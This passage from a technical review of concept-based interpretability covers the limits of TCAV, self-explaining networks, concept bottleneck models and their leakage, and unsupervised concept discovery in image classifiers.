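The same experiment revealed an error that smoothing can't remove. Schnoor and colleagues computed one reference direction from all the birds and another from comparisons within each species. The two directions could give considerably different scores for the same attribute, because the first direction also captures which species tend to have that attribute.

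### Layers that disagree

A CAV belongs to one layer, but users usually want to know about the whole network. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, asked whether CAVs in two layers can mean the same thing. Let $f$ compute the later layer's activations from the earlier layer's. The two CAVs are consistent if, for every input,

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2.$$

An ordinary ReLU unit breaks this rule. Moving its input from 2 to 3 raises the output by 1, but moving it from −3 to −2 changes nothing, so no single $v_2$ fits both cases. Nicolson and colleagues proved that the equation can hold only if $f$ is the sum of a linear function and a periodic function with period $v_1$, which a trained network is unlikely to compute. For "striped" in a ResNet-50, even a $v_2$ optimised to satisfy the equation left an error.

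To see the effect on TCAV scores, they built Elements, a set of artificial images in which they could choose the shape, colour and texture of every object. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence when measured at one layer and a negative influence at the next. The usual check on a CAV's quality, the accuracy of its classifier, would not have revealed this conflict, because the classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer.

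Such contradictions are a minority. Nicolson and colleagues scored agreement between layers from 0, when half the layers point each way, to 1, when all point the same way. The average was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. But 23% of the concept and class pairs on Elements and 14% on ImageNet scored 0.5 or less. With four layers, a score of 0.5 means that three point one way and one points the other. The researchers advise testing several layers.

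Aslam and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the classifier and propose using only the penultimate layer as a stand-in for the last few. They measure agreement as 1 minus the average difference between two layers' TCAV scores. On images of skin lesions, agreement between the pooled layer of a ResNet-50 and each of the five layers before it was 0.89 to 1.00 with pattern-based CAVs and 0.68 to 0.76 with support vector machines. The result reversed on ImageNet, where agreement at the earliest of the five layers fell to 0.24 with pattern-based CAVs, against 0.44 with support vector machines, and the researchers recommend support vector machines for that dataset. In a DenseNet trained on faces, agreement was only 0.20 even for the nearest layer.

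Aslam and colleagues proved that the TCAV score at the penultimate layer can only be 0 or 1 if only a linear layer follows. The class score is then $w \cdot h + b$ and its gradient is $w$ for every image, so all images have the same slope, $w \cdot v$. Computing this one dot product replaces computing gradients for all the images, which cut computing time by 13% to 32% in their tests. However, some of the high agreement between late layers may simply mean that their scores have all reached the same extreme.

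### Correlated concepts

Two concepts that occur together tend to get similar CAVs. Nicolson and colleagues showed this by training three networks, each on a different version of Elements. In the first version, colour and shape were independent. In the second, only triangles could be red, and in the third, "red" and "triangle" always occurred together. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were unrelated in the first network, slightly similar in the second and almost identical in the third.

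The slight similarity was enough to produce a misleading TCAV score. For the class "striped triangles", "red" scored high in the second network but not in the first, although colour was not part of the class definition. The second network had found all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images, so the researchers consider it unlikely to have used colour. Perfect accuracy does not quite prove this, since a network could give red some weight without making a mistake.

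Their remedy is to compute the cosine similarity between all the CAVs, which measures how closely two directions align, and to compare the results with the concepts' meanings. They tried this on a ResNet-50 that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. With random images as negative examples, the classifiers for medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate. Using images that doctors had labelled as lacking the concept raised this to between 60% and 75%. But the CAV for regular blood vessels was then most similar to the one for its opposite, irregular vessels, probably because the two shared negative examples.

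Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could support an interpretation. Yet many of the TCAV scores had looked convincing, because they were consistent across layers and high for irregular features in malignant lesions. TCAV scores can evidently agree with medical knowledge even when the CAVs don't represent their concepts. Earlier studies had taken such agreement as support for TCAV.

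Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trace the problem to testing each concept separately. Suppose a layer encodes only a person's sex, and income has a correlation of 0.6 with sex. Tested alone, income explains $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of the layer's variance, but it explains no additional variance once sex is included.

ICON therefore analyses all the concepts together with the outcome the network predicts. It first finds combinations of concepts that vary most closely with combinations of activations. Within each combination, it takes the concepts in order of weight and credits each one only with the variance that the earlier ones did not explain. The shares of the concepts, the outcome and the unexplained remainder add up to 1, so users can compare layers and see whether their list of concepts is incomplete.

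Rane and colleagues used simulated images with known answers to measure error on a scale from 0 (exact) to 1 (complete disagreement). ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 in the last two layers before the output, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods, which included ordinary and pattern-based CAVs. At the output, a standard regression measure did marginally better. An error of 0.34 is still large, but ICON rarely assigned importance to irrelevant concepts. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance assigned to the irrelevant ones grew by at most a fifth with ICON, compared with eight to twelve times with linear probes.

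The researchers tested a skin-image classifier, trained without any pictures of a microscope lens, on images in which they had pasted a lens onto many of the melanomas. ICON gave the lens under 1% of the importance in the last two layers, while both kinds of CAV still rated it highly. When they repeated the test with a timestamp that was absent from every network's training images, pattern-based CAVs gave it about 9%, and ordinary CAVs gave it between 0.5% and 11%, depending on the set of images. Pattern-based CAVs therefore reduce the noise but do not solve the problem of correlation.

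No calculation can determine which of two correlated concepts accounts for the variance they share, and ICON assigns all of it to the stronger one. This suits a search for false alarms, but if a network used two correlated concepts, such as sex and income, ICON would underrate the weaker one. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend confirming its results by other means. In a network that recognised binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, ICON attributed the output mainly to sex. When the researchers retrained the network on a subsample in which sex no longer correlated with drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to chance. The smaller amount of data may explain part of the fall, but the result is consistent with ICON's attribution.

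### Position in the image

A CAV can also encode where the concept appears. In a convolutional layer, it has one weight for each unit at each position. Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking for location dependence by mapping the length of the weight vector at each position. When they trained CAVs on examples with the concept on one side of the image, the map was close to zero on the other side, so activations there contributed almost nothing to the TCAV score.

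In the melanoma study, the CAV for dark borders was strongest at the top of the image, even though borders can appear on any side. Randomly flipping the examples made the classifiers more accurate but changed the CAV's spatial map only a little.

A pair of CAVs deliberately made for different positions can also show whether a network treats the same pattern differently depending on where it appears. For a network trained to recognise striped triangles on the left, "stripes on the left" had high TCAV scores, while the scores for "stripes on the right" often did not differ significantly from chance.

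### Altered examples

Everything in TCAV depends on a few dozen concept images, and someone who can edit those images can change the result without touching the network. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, demonstrated this with changes of at most 8 on the 255-point scale of each colour value. For each concept image $x_i$, they searched for the change $\delta_i$ that brought its activations closest to the average $\mu$ of a different concept:

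$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} \left\| f(x_i + \delta) - \mu \right\|$$

They altered corgi photographs in this way, with honeycomb textures as the target. The corgi CAV then pointed towards honeycombs, and its scores for the class "honeycomb" rose in every layer. The same happened with dumbbells and bubbly textures. These scores were average slopes, so they measured both the size and the sign of the effect.

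The attack also works in reverse. Brown and Kvinge used one network to alter pictures of stripes to resemble unrelated images, then tested the altered pictures on two other networks, one of them a vision transformer, which has a very different design. Every layer they plotted was sensitive to stripes when recognising zebras before the attack, and none was afterwards. The attack was less consistent in other tests. For green snakes, the score for "scaly" hardly changed in one layer and fell sharply in another.

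This attack is a risk for an outside auditor who accepts example images from the company under audit, but not for people who photograph and store their own. Trying several independent sets of images would help protect against it.

### Concepts without a single direction

All these repairs assume that one direction, or a weighted sum, can represent a concept. The concept activation regions of Crabbé and van der Schaar avoid this assumption. ICON places any curved part of a concept in its unexplained remainder, where users can't distinguish it from a concept they forgot to include.

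### Removing a concept from a network

Some researchers use CAVs to correct networks that rely on a misleading cue, such as a watermark. One method inserts an extra step after a layer:

$$h(a) = a - v\,v^\top (a - z)$$

Here $v$ is the CAV, scaled to length 1, and $z$ is the average activation of images without the cue. The step gives every image the same value along $v$. In the example with stripes and brightness, removing (1, 0) leaves only $x_2 = d$, which contains no stripes, but removing (1, −1) leaves $x_1 + x_2 = s + 2d$, which still does. A wrong direction does more harm here than in a probe, where (1, −1) would have given perfect accuracy. A second method retrains the later layers and penalises the square of the slope along the CAV.

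Delzer and Bender compared both methods with three others under difficult conditions. In most of their datasets, the misleading cue matched the class in 98% of the images of at least one class, and the rarest combination appeared in only eight training images. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the rest. The most consistent of these used no CAVs. It generated edited versions of images that changed the network's answer, and a teacher then checked whether the true class had changed too. The CAV methods need labels that say which images contain the cue, and automatic labelling worked poorly for complex cues. They also require choosing a layer, which is hard when the validation set has only two images of the rarest combination.

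### Which uses survive

A TCAV score takes little work to compute and can still suggest hypotheses to check in the training images. It is most reliable for concepts as easy to separate as a caption, and even then the effect should have the same sign across several layers and new sets of concept images.

A small difference between two scores is weak evidence that one concept matters more than the other, and no score alone can show whether a network uses someone's sex or race. Showing this requires an intervention, such as editing only that attribute or retraining on balanced data, as Rane and colleagues did for sex.

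## Networks built to explain themselves (2018 to 2026)

The methods described so far search a trained network for concepts, and they need a further experiment to show that the network uses what they find. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) instead introduced a network that computes a few concept values and predicts from their weighted sum, so the numbers in the explanation also produce the prediction. Concept bottleneck models, introduced in 2020, also predict from concept values, but use concepts that people named in advance. Later researchers found that both kinds of network could predict correctly even when their concept values didn't mean what they seemed to.

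### From linear regression to learned concepts

Linear regression predicts a number from the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ as

$$f(x) = \theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i x_i.$$

People can understand such a model because each input is something they can measure, each coefficient $\theta_i$ gives the size and direction of that input's effect, and the effects add up. But the model is too rigid for tasks like recognising images, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola made it more flexible in two steps.

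They first let the coefficients depend on the input, so that a neural network computes a new set $\theta(x)$ for every example. Without further limits, this model is nearly as powerful as any deep network and no easier to interpret, because two almost identical inputs could receive completely different coefficients. They then replaced the raw inputs, such as pixels, with a small number of concept values $h_i(x)$ from a second network:

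$$f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

A classifier has one set of coefficients per class. Suppose a network for handwritten digits has three concepts and receives an image of a 7:

| Concept | Value $h_i$ | Coefficient for "7" | Contribution | Coefficient for "2" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal stroke | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Closed loop | 0.1 | −1.5 | −0.15 | −0.2 | −0.02 |
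| Horizontal bar | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| Score | | | 2.25 | | 1.15 |

The network predicts 7. If 7 and 2 were the only classes, softmax would give 7 a probability of 75%. Without the diagonal stroke, 7 would score 0.45 and 2 would score 0.70, so the network would predict 2.

### The stability penalty and the concept terms

A coefficient is only useful to a reader if it describes how the output responds to the concept. For example, if a model has a single input $x$, with concept $h(x) = x$ and coefficient $\theta(x) = x$, its output is $f(x) = x^2$. At $x = 3$ the coefficient is 3, but the slope of the output is 6 because the coefficient grows with the input.

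Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola derived a penalty for this mismatch from the chain rule. If the coefficients were constant, the slope of the output would be $\nabla_x f = \theta^\top J_h(x)$, where the matrix $J_h(x)$ holds the slope of every concept with respect to every input. The penalty measures how far the network departs from this:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \left\| \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_h(x) \right\|$$

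By the product rule, the difference inside the bars equals $\sum_i h_i(x) \nabla_x \theta_i(x)$, the part of the slope that comes from changing coefficients. In the example with $x^2$, the penalty at $x = 3$ is 6 − 3 = 3. When the penalty is close to zero, the network behaves like a linear model with fixed coefficients near each input. The penalty doesn't limit how abruptly the concept values change, because the sum doesn't include their slopes.

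The concepts themselves come from an autoencoder, in which a decoder tries to rebuild the input from the concept values alone. This pushes the concepts to preserve information about the input. A sparsity term keeps most values near zero, so that a few concepts with little overlap describe each input. The full training objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_y + \lambda \mathcal{L}_\theta + \xi \mathcal{L}_h,$$

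where $\mathcal{L}_y$ penalises wrong answers, $\mathcal{L}_h$ covers the reconstruction and sparsity terms, and $\lambda$ and $\xi$ set the balance. To find out what a concept means, a person looks at the training examples with the highest values for it. Nothing in the objective requires those examples to have a nameable property in common.

### What the tests covered

The stability penalty lowered the network's accuracy on MNIST test digits only slightly, from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% with the strongest one ($\lambda = 1$). On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network reached 78.56%, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider normal for its size. They also used COMPAS, a set of records about defendants, labelled with the risk scores of a commercial program that US courts consult when granting bail. The network reached 82.02% on these records,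 compared with 78.54% for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier.

However, the COMPAS network had no learned concepts. For COMPAS and several standard tables from the UCI repository, the researchers set $h(x) = x$, so the "concepts" were the columns of the table. They tried learned concepts only on the two sets of small images. On MNIST, one concept seemed to represent the diagonal strokes common in 7s, and another seemed to represent stylised 2s. On CIFAR-10, the concepts were mostly dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. The network mistook one deer for a ship, and its explanation suggested that a blue background caused the error.

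Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared their explanations with those of LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that query a trained model on altered inputs and fit a simple model around one example. To test faithfulness, they removed one feature at a time and checked whether the drop in the predicted class's probability matched the importance the explanation had assigned to it. They reported an advantage for the self-explaining network, but the test favors its design. Removing a feature from this network means setting its coefficient to zero, which lowers the score by exactly $\theta_i h_i$, or 1.80 for the diagonal stroke in the example, so a close match is almost guaranteed. Other models have no such coefficient, so the tester has to replace the feature with an arbitrary value.

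For stability, they searched the neighbourhood of each input $x$ for the input $x'$ with the largest ratio

$$\frac{\|\theta(x) - \theta(x')\|}{\|h(x) - h(x')\|}.$$

For the other methods, the researchers divided the change in the explanation by the change in the raw input. The self-explaining network was consistently and substantially more stable. In one example, faint noise changed the probability of a digit by at most 0.0001 but visibly altered the explanations from the other methods. However, the self-explaining network's ratio can be misleading because its denominator is the change in the concept values. If a small change to the image changes those values a lot, the denominator grows and the network looks more stable.

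### A 9 with the concepts of a 2

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, attacked this weak point. They trained a self-explaining network with 12 concepts on MNIST and searched for altered images $x'$ that minimise

$$\|h(x') - h(x_t)\| + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_y(f(x'), y).$$

The first term pulls the concept values towards those of a target image $x_t$ from another class, and the second keeps the predicted label $y$ unchanged. No pixel value could change by more than 0.3. In the main example, an altered 9 still looked like a 9, but its concept values were close to those of a 2. The network still classified it as a 9, and the coefficients hardly changed. Across the test set, altered images were typically closer to an image of another digit than ordinary images are to their nearest neighbour of the same digit.

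It is surprising that the prediction did not change, since the concept values are supposed to determine it. Zheng and colleagues had expected the coefficients to change as well and left the question open. Perhaps the coefficients already identify the digit. The network that computes them receives the whole image, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola deliberately gave it most of the model's capacity. In the extreme case, the concept values could all be constant and the coefficients alone could determine the class.

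Zheng and colleagues also attacked a network that compares each image with 15 learned prototypes and weights the distances with fixed coefficients, which are perfectly stable by the ratio above. One image of a 2 was originally 0.23 from the nearest prototype of a 2. After they altered it, it was closer to a prototype of a 0 (0.94) than to any prototype of a 2 (1.12 for the nearest), but the network still classified it as a 2. They proposed adding a stability requirement for $h$ or training $h$ on altered images.

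Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, credit the 2018 network with pioneering input-dependent coefficients for this purpose. Later designs in their list constrain the coefficients in other ways, such as building the constraint into the architecture or letting only a few features contribute.

### Concept bottleneck models

Learned concepts may also differ from the ones an expert would use. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested this on knee X-rays and found that linear probes recovered clinical concepts such as bone spurs about as poorly from a self-explaining network as from an ordinary one. They therefore trained their network directly on the clinical concepts.

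A concept bottleneck model has the form $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. The concept predictor $g$ turns the input into one value per named concept, and the label predictor $f$ computes the answer from those values alone. Koh and colleagues converted ordinary networks by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept. Researchers had built similar models for faces and animals in 2009, but networks trained directly on the task soon became more accurate.

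The two parts can learn in three ways:

| Scheme | Concept predictor $g$ | Label predictor $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Learns the true concepts | Learns from the true concepts |
| Sequential | Learns the true concepts, then stays fixed | Learns from the values that $g$ predicts |
| Joint | Learns the concepts and the labels together | Learns at the same time as $g$ |

Joint training minimises the label error plus $\lambda$ times the concept error. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network trained without the concepts.

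Koh and colleagues tested the models on two tasks. For 36,369 knee X-rays, the model graded arthritis on a four-level scale using ten concepts that radiologists assess. For 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, it named the species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Because the bird annotations were noisy, the researchers gave all birds of a species the same attributes by majority vote. In the table, knee errors are root mean square errors, a measure of the typical distance from the right value:

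| Model | Knee grade | Bird species | Knee concepts | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 (probe) | 9.3% (probe) |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. This is a favourable case, since radiologists base the grade on these concepts. On the birds, the bottleneck models were 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network. The last two columns are also relevant to TCAV, which uses linear probes to find its directions. In both tasks, a probe on an ordinary network recovered the experts' concepts less accurately than a bottleneck did.

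Bottleneck models were also more accurate when backgrounds were misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted birds of each species onto one kind of scene for training, then shuffled the scenes for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, and the joint bottleneck model 48.2%. Because several species share each attribute, it appears against many backgrounds and is harder to confuse with any one of them.

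### Correcting a concept

A bottleneck lets a user correct the model while it is running. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, she can overwrite the model's value for that concept, and $f$ computes a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such a user by replacing predicted concept values with the true ones. On the X-rays, two corrections reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten concepts corrected, the independent model did best, because its label predictor had learned from true concept values.

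On the birds, correction had a large effect only when it covered several groups of attributes, and it did not help the joint model, which had been the most accurate bottleneck without it. The joint model passed on unbounded scores instead of probabilities, so the researchers had to pick an arbitrary high or low score to stand for "present" or "absent", and they suspected this was the cause. A version that passed on probabilities misclassified more birds (22.4%) but responded better to correction. On the X-rays, a joint model trained with very little weight on concepts ($\lambda = 0.01$) made slightly worse predictions when its concept values were replaced with the true ones.

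These simulations are optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge. The simulated user never misjudges a bird and always enters the attribute typical of its species, even if the bird in the photograph is an exception. A correction changes only what the model computes, so it doesn't predict what would happen if a surgeon removed a patient's bone spur.

### How concept values leak

A more general explanation for the failed corrections is leakage, which occurs when concept values carry information about the answer that the concepts themselves don't contain. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates it with a classifier that has only the concepts "fur" and "tail". These can't distinguish cats from dogs, since both animals have both. Suppose $g$ gives cats 0.95 for fur and 0.90 for tail, and gives dogs 0.90 for fur and 0.95 for tail.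 Every value correctly indicates that the feature is present, but the label predictor can subtract tail from fur and get +0.05 for every cat and −0.05 for every dog. If a user now corrects a dog's fur from 0.90 to 1, the difference becomes +0.05 and the model answers "cat".

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, exposed leakage by training knee models with only one of the ten concepts at a time. A predictor that received the true value of that concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint bottleneck, with the same single concept, had an error between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as with all ten (0.42). Although the single number was labelled as one clinical sign, it evidently carried much of the information about the grade.

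Margeloiu and colleagues also made attribution maps for the bird concepts. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the one for "leg colour" missed the leg, even when the two parts of the model had been trained independently. They caution that such maps may not suit bottleneck models. The majority vote could also explain the result, because it gives all birds of a species the same attributes, so anything that identifies the species also predicts its leg colour.

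Margeloiu and colleagues thought that joint training caused the leakage, because it rewards $g$ for helping to predict the label. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that leakage also happens when $g$ is trained without any information about the task. They trained a concept predictor for "is a 4" and "is a 5" on digits that included no 4s or 5s, then froze it and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only its two outputs. The correct answer for both concepts was always "no", so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

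This works because a probability, unlike a yes-or-no answer, reflects how far an image lies from the boundary of the concept, and therefore something about where it lies relative to the other images. The probabilities for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the digit images' positions along the direction in which they vary most, and that position alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

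Leakage gets worse when a concept is missing from the list. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three hidden numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. Those two concepts determine the answer only when they agree. The best possible AUC (the chance of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case) from these concepts alone is therefore 0.875, but the joint model reached 0.999. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept did not help, because the unit did not reliably learn it. Forcing the concept values to be uncorrelated also failed, because uncorrelated values can still depend on each other.

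Accuracy does not reveal any of this and may even improve. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) therefore defines leakage as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy achievable with the true concepts, counting negative differences as zero. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures it with one classifier that uses the true concepts and another that uses the predicted ones. Both classifiers start with the concepts least related to the answer, which should help little in predicting it if there is no leakage. One example in the paper is a model that recognises the class "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

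### Repairs, and a defence

The most direct repair is to pass on only "yes" or "no". Havasi and colleagues compared such hard bottlenecks with soft ones, which pass on probabilities, using the bird photographs:

| Bottleneck | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint ($\lambda = 1$) | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 0.1% | 82.1% |
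| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The third row uses the weight that Koh and colleagues chose for birds. Their joint model had an average error of 3.1% per concept, or three or four mistakes per photograph across 112 concepts. Almost no photograph had an entirely correct list of concepts, yet this model identified the species correctly more often than any other in the table.

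The last row is Havasi and colleagues' own design. It predicts each concept from the image and the concepts it has already predicted, so it can learn, for instance, that fur and scales exclude each other. It nearly closed the accuracy gap, and corrections improved it but made the sequential and joint soft models worse. The researchers also added unnamed yes-or-no units for cases where the concept list is incomplete. A user can leave these units out of a prediction when the explanation must be complete. On hospital records, predicting concepts one at a time made each pass through the training data about seven times slower.

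Hard (yes-or-no) concepts may not stop leakage entirely. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless ones captured a good deal about the digit images. Each answer shows which side of a boundary the image lies on, and enough answers together locate it.

Other fixes keep the probabilities but try to remove the leaked information from them. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, obtain the probabilities by randomly switching off units during prediction. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists designs that add unnamed concepts to the bottleneck, on the theory that information leaks into the named concepts because the bottleneck has no other room for it. Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with a spare unit is evidence against relying on this. Concept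 embedding models, which represent each concept as a vector, recover accuracy when concepts are missing, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that the richer vectors probably leak more.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) questions whether leakage needs fixing at all. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage has to be inaccurate. With only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, an independent bottleneck named 47.61% of the species correctly. A model with 500 additional unnamed units named 73.31%, predicted the 22 concepts about equally well and responded better to corrections. This model needed one change in training, an extra loss term that penalises wrong answers when the true concept values are filled in. The term teaches the label predictor to rely on the named units for the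 information they cover.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, compared with 4.45 for two independent bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting weights. This shows that the two models use the named concepts in much the same way, but not how much the 500 unnamed units contribute together. Those units presumably account for most of the 26-point gain. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the leaky model's explanation is partial, but points out that a bottleneck without leakage offers no fuller explanation and is less accurate. The argument is convincing for a user who wants to correct a model, but offers little to an auditor who needs to know everything a decision depended on.

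### Bottlenecks without concept labels

The bird and knee models needed people to annotate every training image. Since 2023, many designs have avoided this by using pretrained models, according to *What's in the Bottle?*, a May 2026 survey of more than 100 papers by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues. Typically, a language model proposes concepts for the task, such as "has a red beak". CLIP, a pair of networks that matches images with text, then scores how well each phrase fits each image, and these scores replace the human annotations. A label predictor, usually linear, learns from the scores. Other designs first find recurring patterns in the activations and then name them.

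The same approach works for text. In a bottleneck for restaurant reviews, a language model might propose concepts such as "overpriced" and "amazing flavours", then judge whether each applies. In some designs, a language model also replaces the label predictor, so a user can correct a concept in conversation. This makes the last step harder to check, because there is no longer a list of weights showing how the concepts produced the answer.

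Automatic labels do not remove leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests a label-free model from 2023 by shuffling the CLIP scores, which destroys the meaning of the concepts. A model that relied on that meaning should fall to chance, which is 10% for CIFAR-10. The label-free model stayed well above chance because its label predictor could recover the class from the continuous values. The test required switching off a filter for poorly matched concepts, which would have discarded all the shuffled ones. It therefore shows how much information can pass through such a bottleneck, but does not measure how much passes through in normal use. The paper's own model, which learns how concepts depend on each other, showed no sign of leakage.

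Knab and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck must lose accuracy whenever its concepts omit something the task requires. Adding concepts or using a more complex label predictor can recover the loss, but makes the model harder to read. Many papers report accuracy without accounting for the number of concepts, which favours long concept lists. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that label-free models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks in their own developers' tests.

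Label-free designs avoid manual annotation, but Knab and colleagues point out that they need a pretrained model that knows the subject, which is a safer assumption for birds than for specialised medical scans. More than 80% of the papers they reviewed deal only with images. Most also use continuous concept values, the kind most prone to leakage, and the field has no standard test for leakage. A low value is often ambiguous because it can mean weak evidence, clear evidence against the concept, or no information. Designs that discover their concepts from the data need neither annotators nor a language model's list of concepts, but they can produce hundreds or thousands of concepts, too many for a person to inspect.

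## Finding concepts without labels (2019 to 2026)

Hand-drawn outlines, example photographs and concept lists limit a search to concepts people thought of in advance. Unsupervised methods group the activations first, and people then name the groups.

### Clustering pieces of photographs

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced ACE (automated concept-based explanation), which explains one class of a trained classifier at a time. They applied it to 100 ImageNet classes in Inception-V3:

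1. Cut 50 photographs of the class into segments of similar pixels, at three resolutions (15, 50 and 80 segments per photograph). Coarse segments tend to contain whole objects, and fine ones contain textures.
2. Stretch each segment to the network's input size and record its activations in a late layer.
3. Group the activation vectors with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of $k$ centres and moves each centre to the average of its vectors, until the groups stop changing.
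4. Discard the segments that lie far from their centre.
5. Use each remaining group as the concept images for a CAV, and compute its TCAV score.

For police vans, the tyres and the police lettering scored high and the asphalt did not. For basketball, the players' jerseys scored higher than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48.

To test whether the groups were coherent, thirty people picked the odd one out of six images. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts from Broden. Naming the concepts was harder, with an average of 56% of participants describing a concept with the word most often given for it or a synonym. For one group of segments, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head".

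To test importance, the researchers added and deleted concepts in 1,000 new photographs. The five highest-scoring concepts alone restored about 80% of the original accuracy. Deleting them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had classified correctly. Neither figure accounts for how much of each picture the five concepts covered, and deleting large areas of a photograph could confuse a network regardless of what those areas showed.

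In another test, they pasted segments of a class's top four concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still identified the class in more than 80% of these images, so its recognition of those classes hardly depends on how the parts are arranged.

### How much a set of concepts explains

Ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still omit something the network depends on. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore asked how much accuracy survives when only the concept values are kept. For each patch of an image, they take the dot product of its activations with each concept direction and set low values to zero. A small network $g$ learns to rebuild the layer's activations from these values $v(x)$, and the unchanged later layers $h$ turn the result into a prediction. The completeness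 score is

$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g P\big[\,y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v(x)))\,\big] - a_r}{P\big[\,y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\,\big] - a_r},$$

where $f$ is the original network, $y$ is the true label and $a_r$ is the accuracy of guessing. If the network is 90% accurate on ten equally common classes, and 74% accurate when it has only the concept values, then $\eta = (0.74 - 0.10)/(0.90 - 0.10) = 0.8$.

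The score measures the set as a whole. Suppose an output depends on whether an odd number of $m$ independent properties are present, each with probability one half. Knowing all but one of them predicts the output no better than chance, so $\eta = 0$, and adding the last property raises $\eta$ to 1.

To divide the score among concepts, Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. Their version, ConceptSHAP, gives concept $i$ the amount by which it raises completeness, averaged over every order in which the concepts could be added:

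$$s_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(m - |S| - 1)!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{i\}) - \eta(S)\big]$$

Suppose "fur" alone has a completeness of 0.6, "grass" alone has 0.5, and the two together have 0.8. Fur adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.45. Grass adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its share is 0.35, and the two shares add up to 0.8.

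Yeh and colleagues also searched for concepts by maximising completeness, with an extra term that keeps each direction close to real image patches and far from the other directions. They tested this on artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, of which only five affected the labels. For each method, only eight people judged the top patches for five discovered concepts. They recognised all five relevant shapes with Yeh and colleagues' method, and on average 3.9 with principal components, 3.8 with k-means and 3.0 with ACE.

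A high score shows that $g$ can recover the answer from the concept values alone, but as Yeh and colleagues point out, this doesn't mean people can understand the concepts. The values are also continuous, so they may carry extra information about the label, much as in a leaking concept bottleneck.

### One matrix, several factorisations

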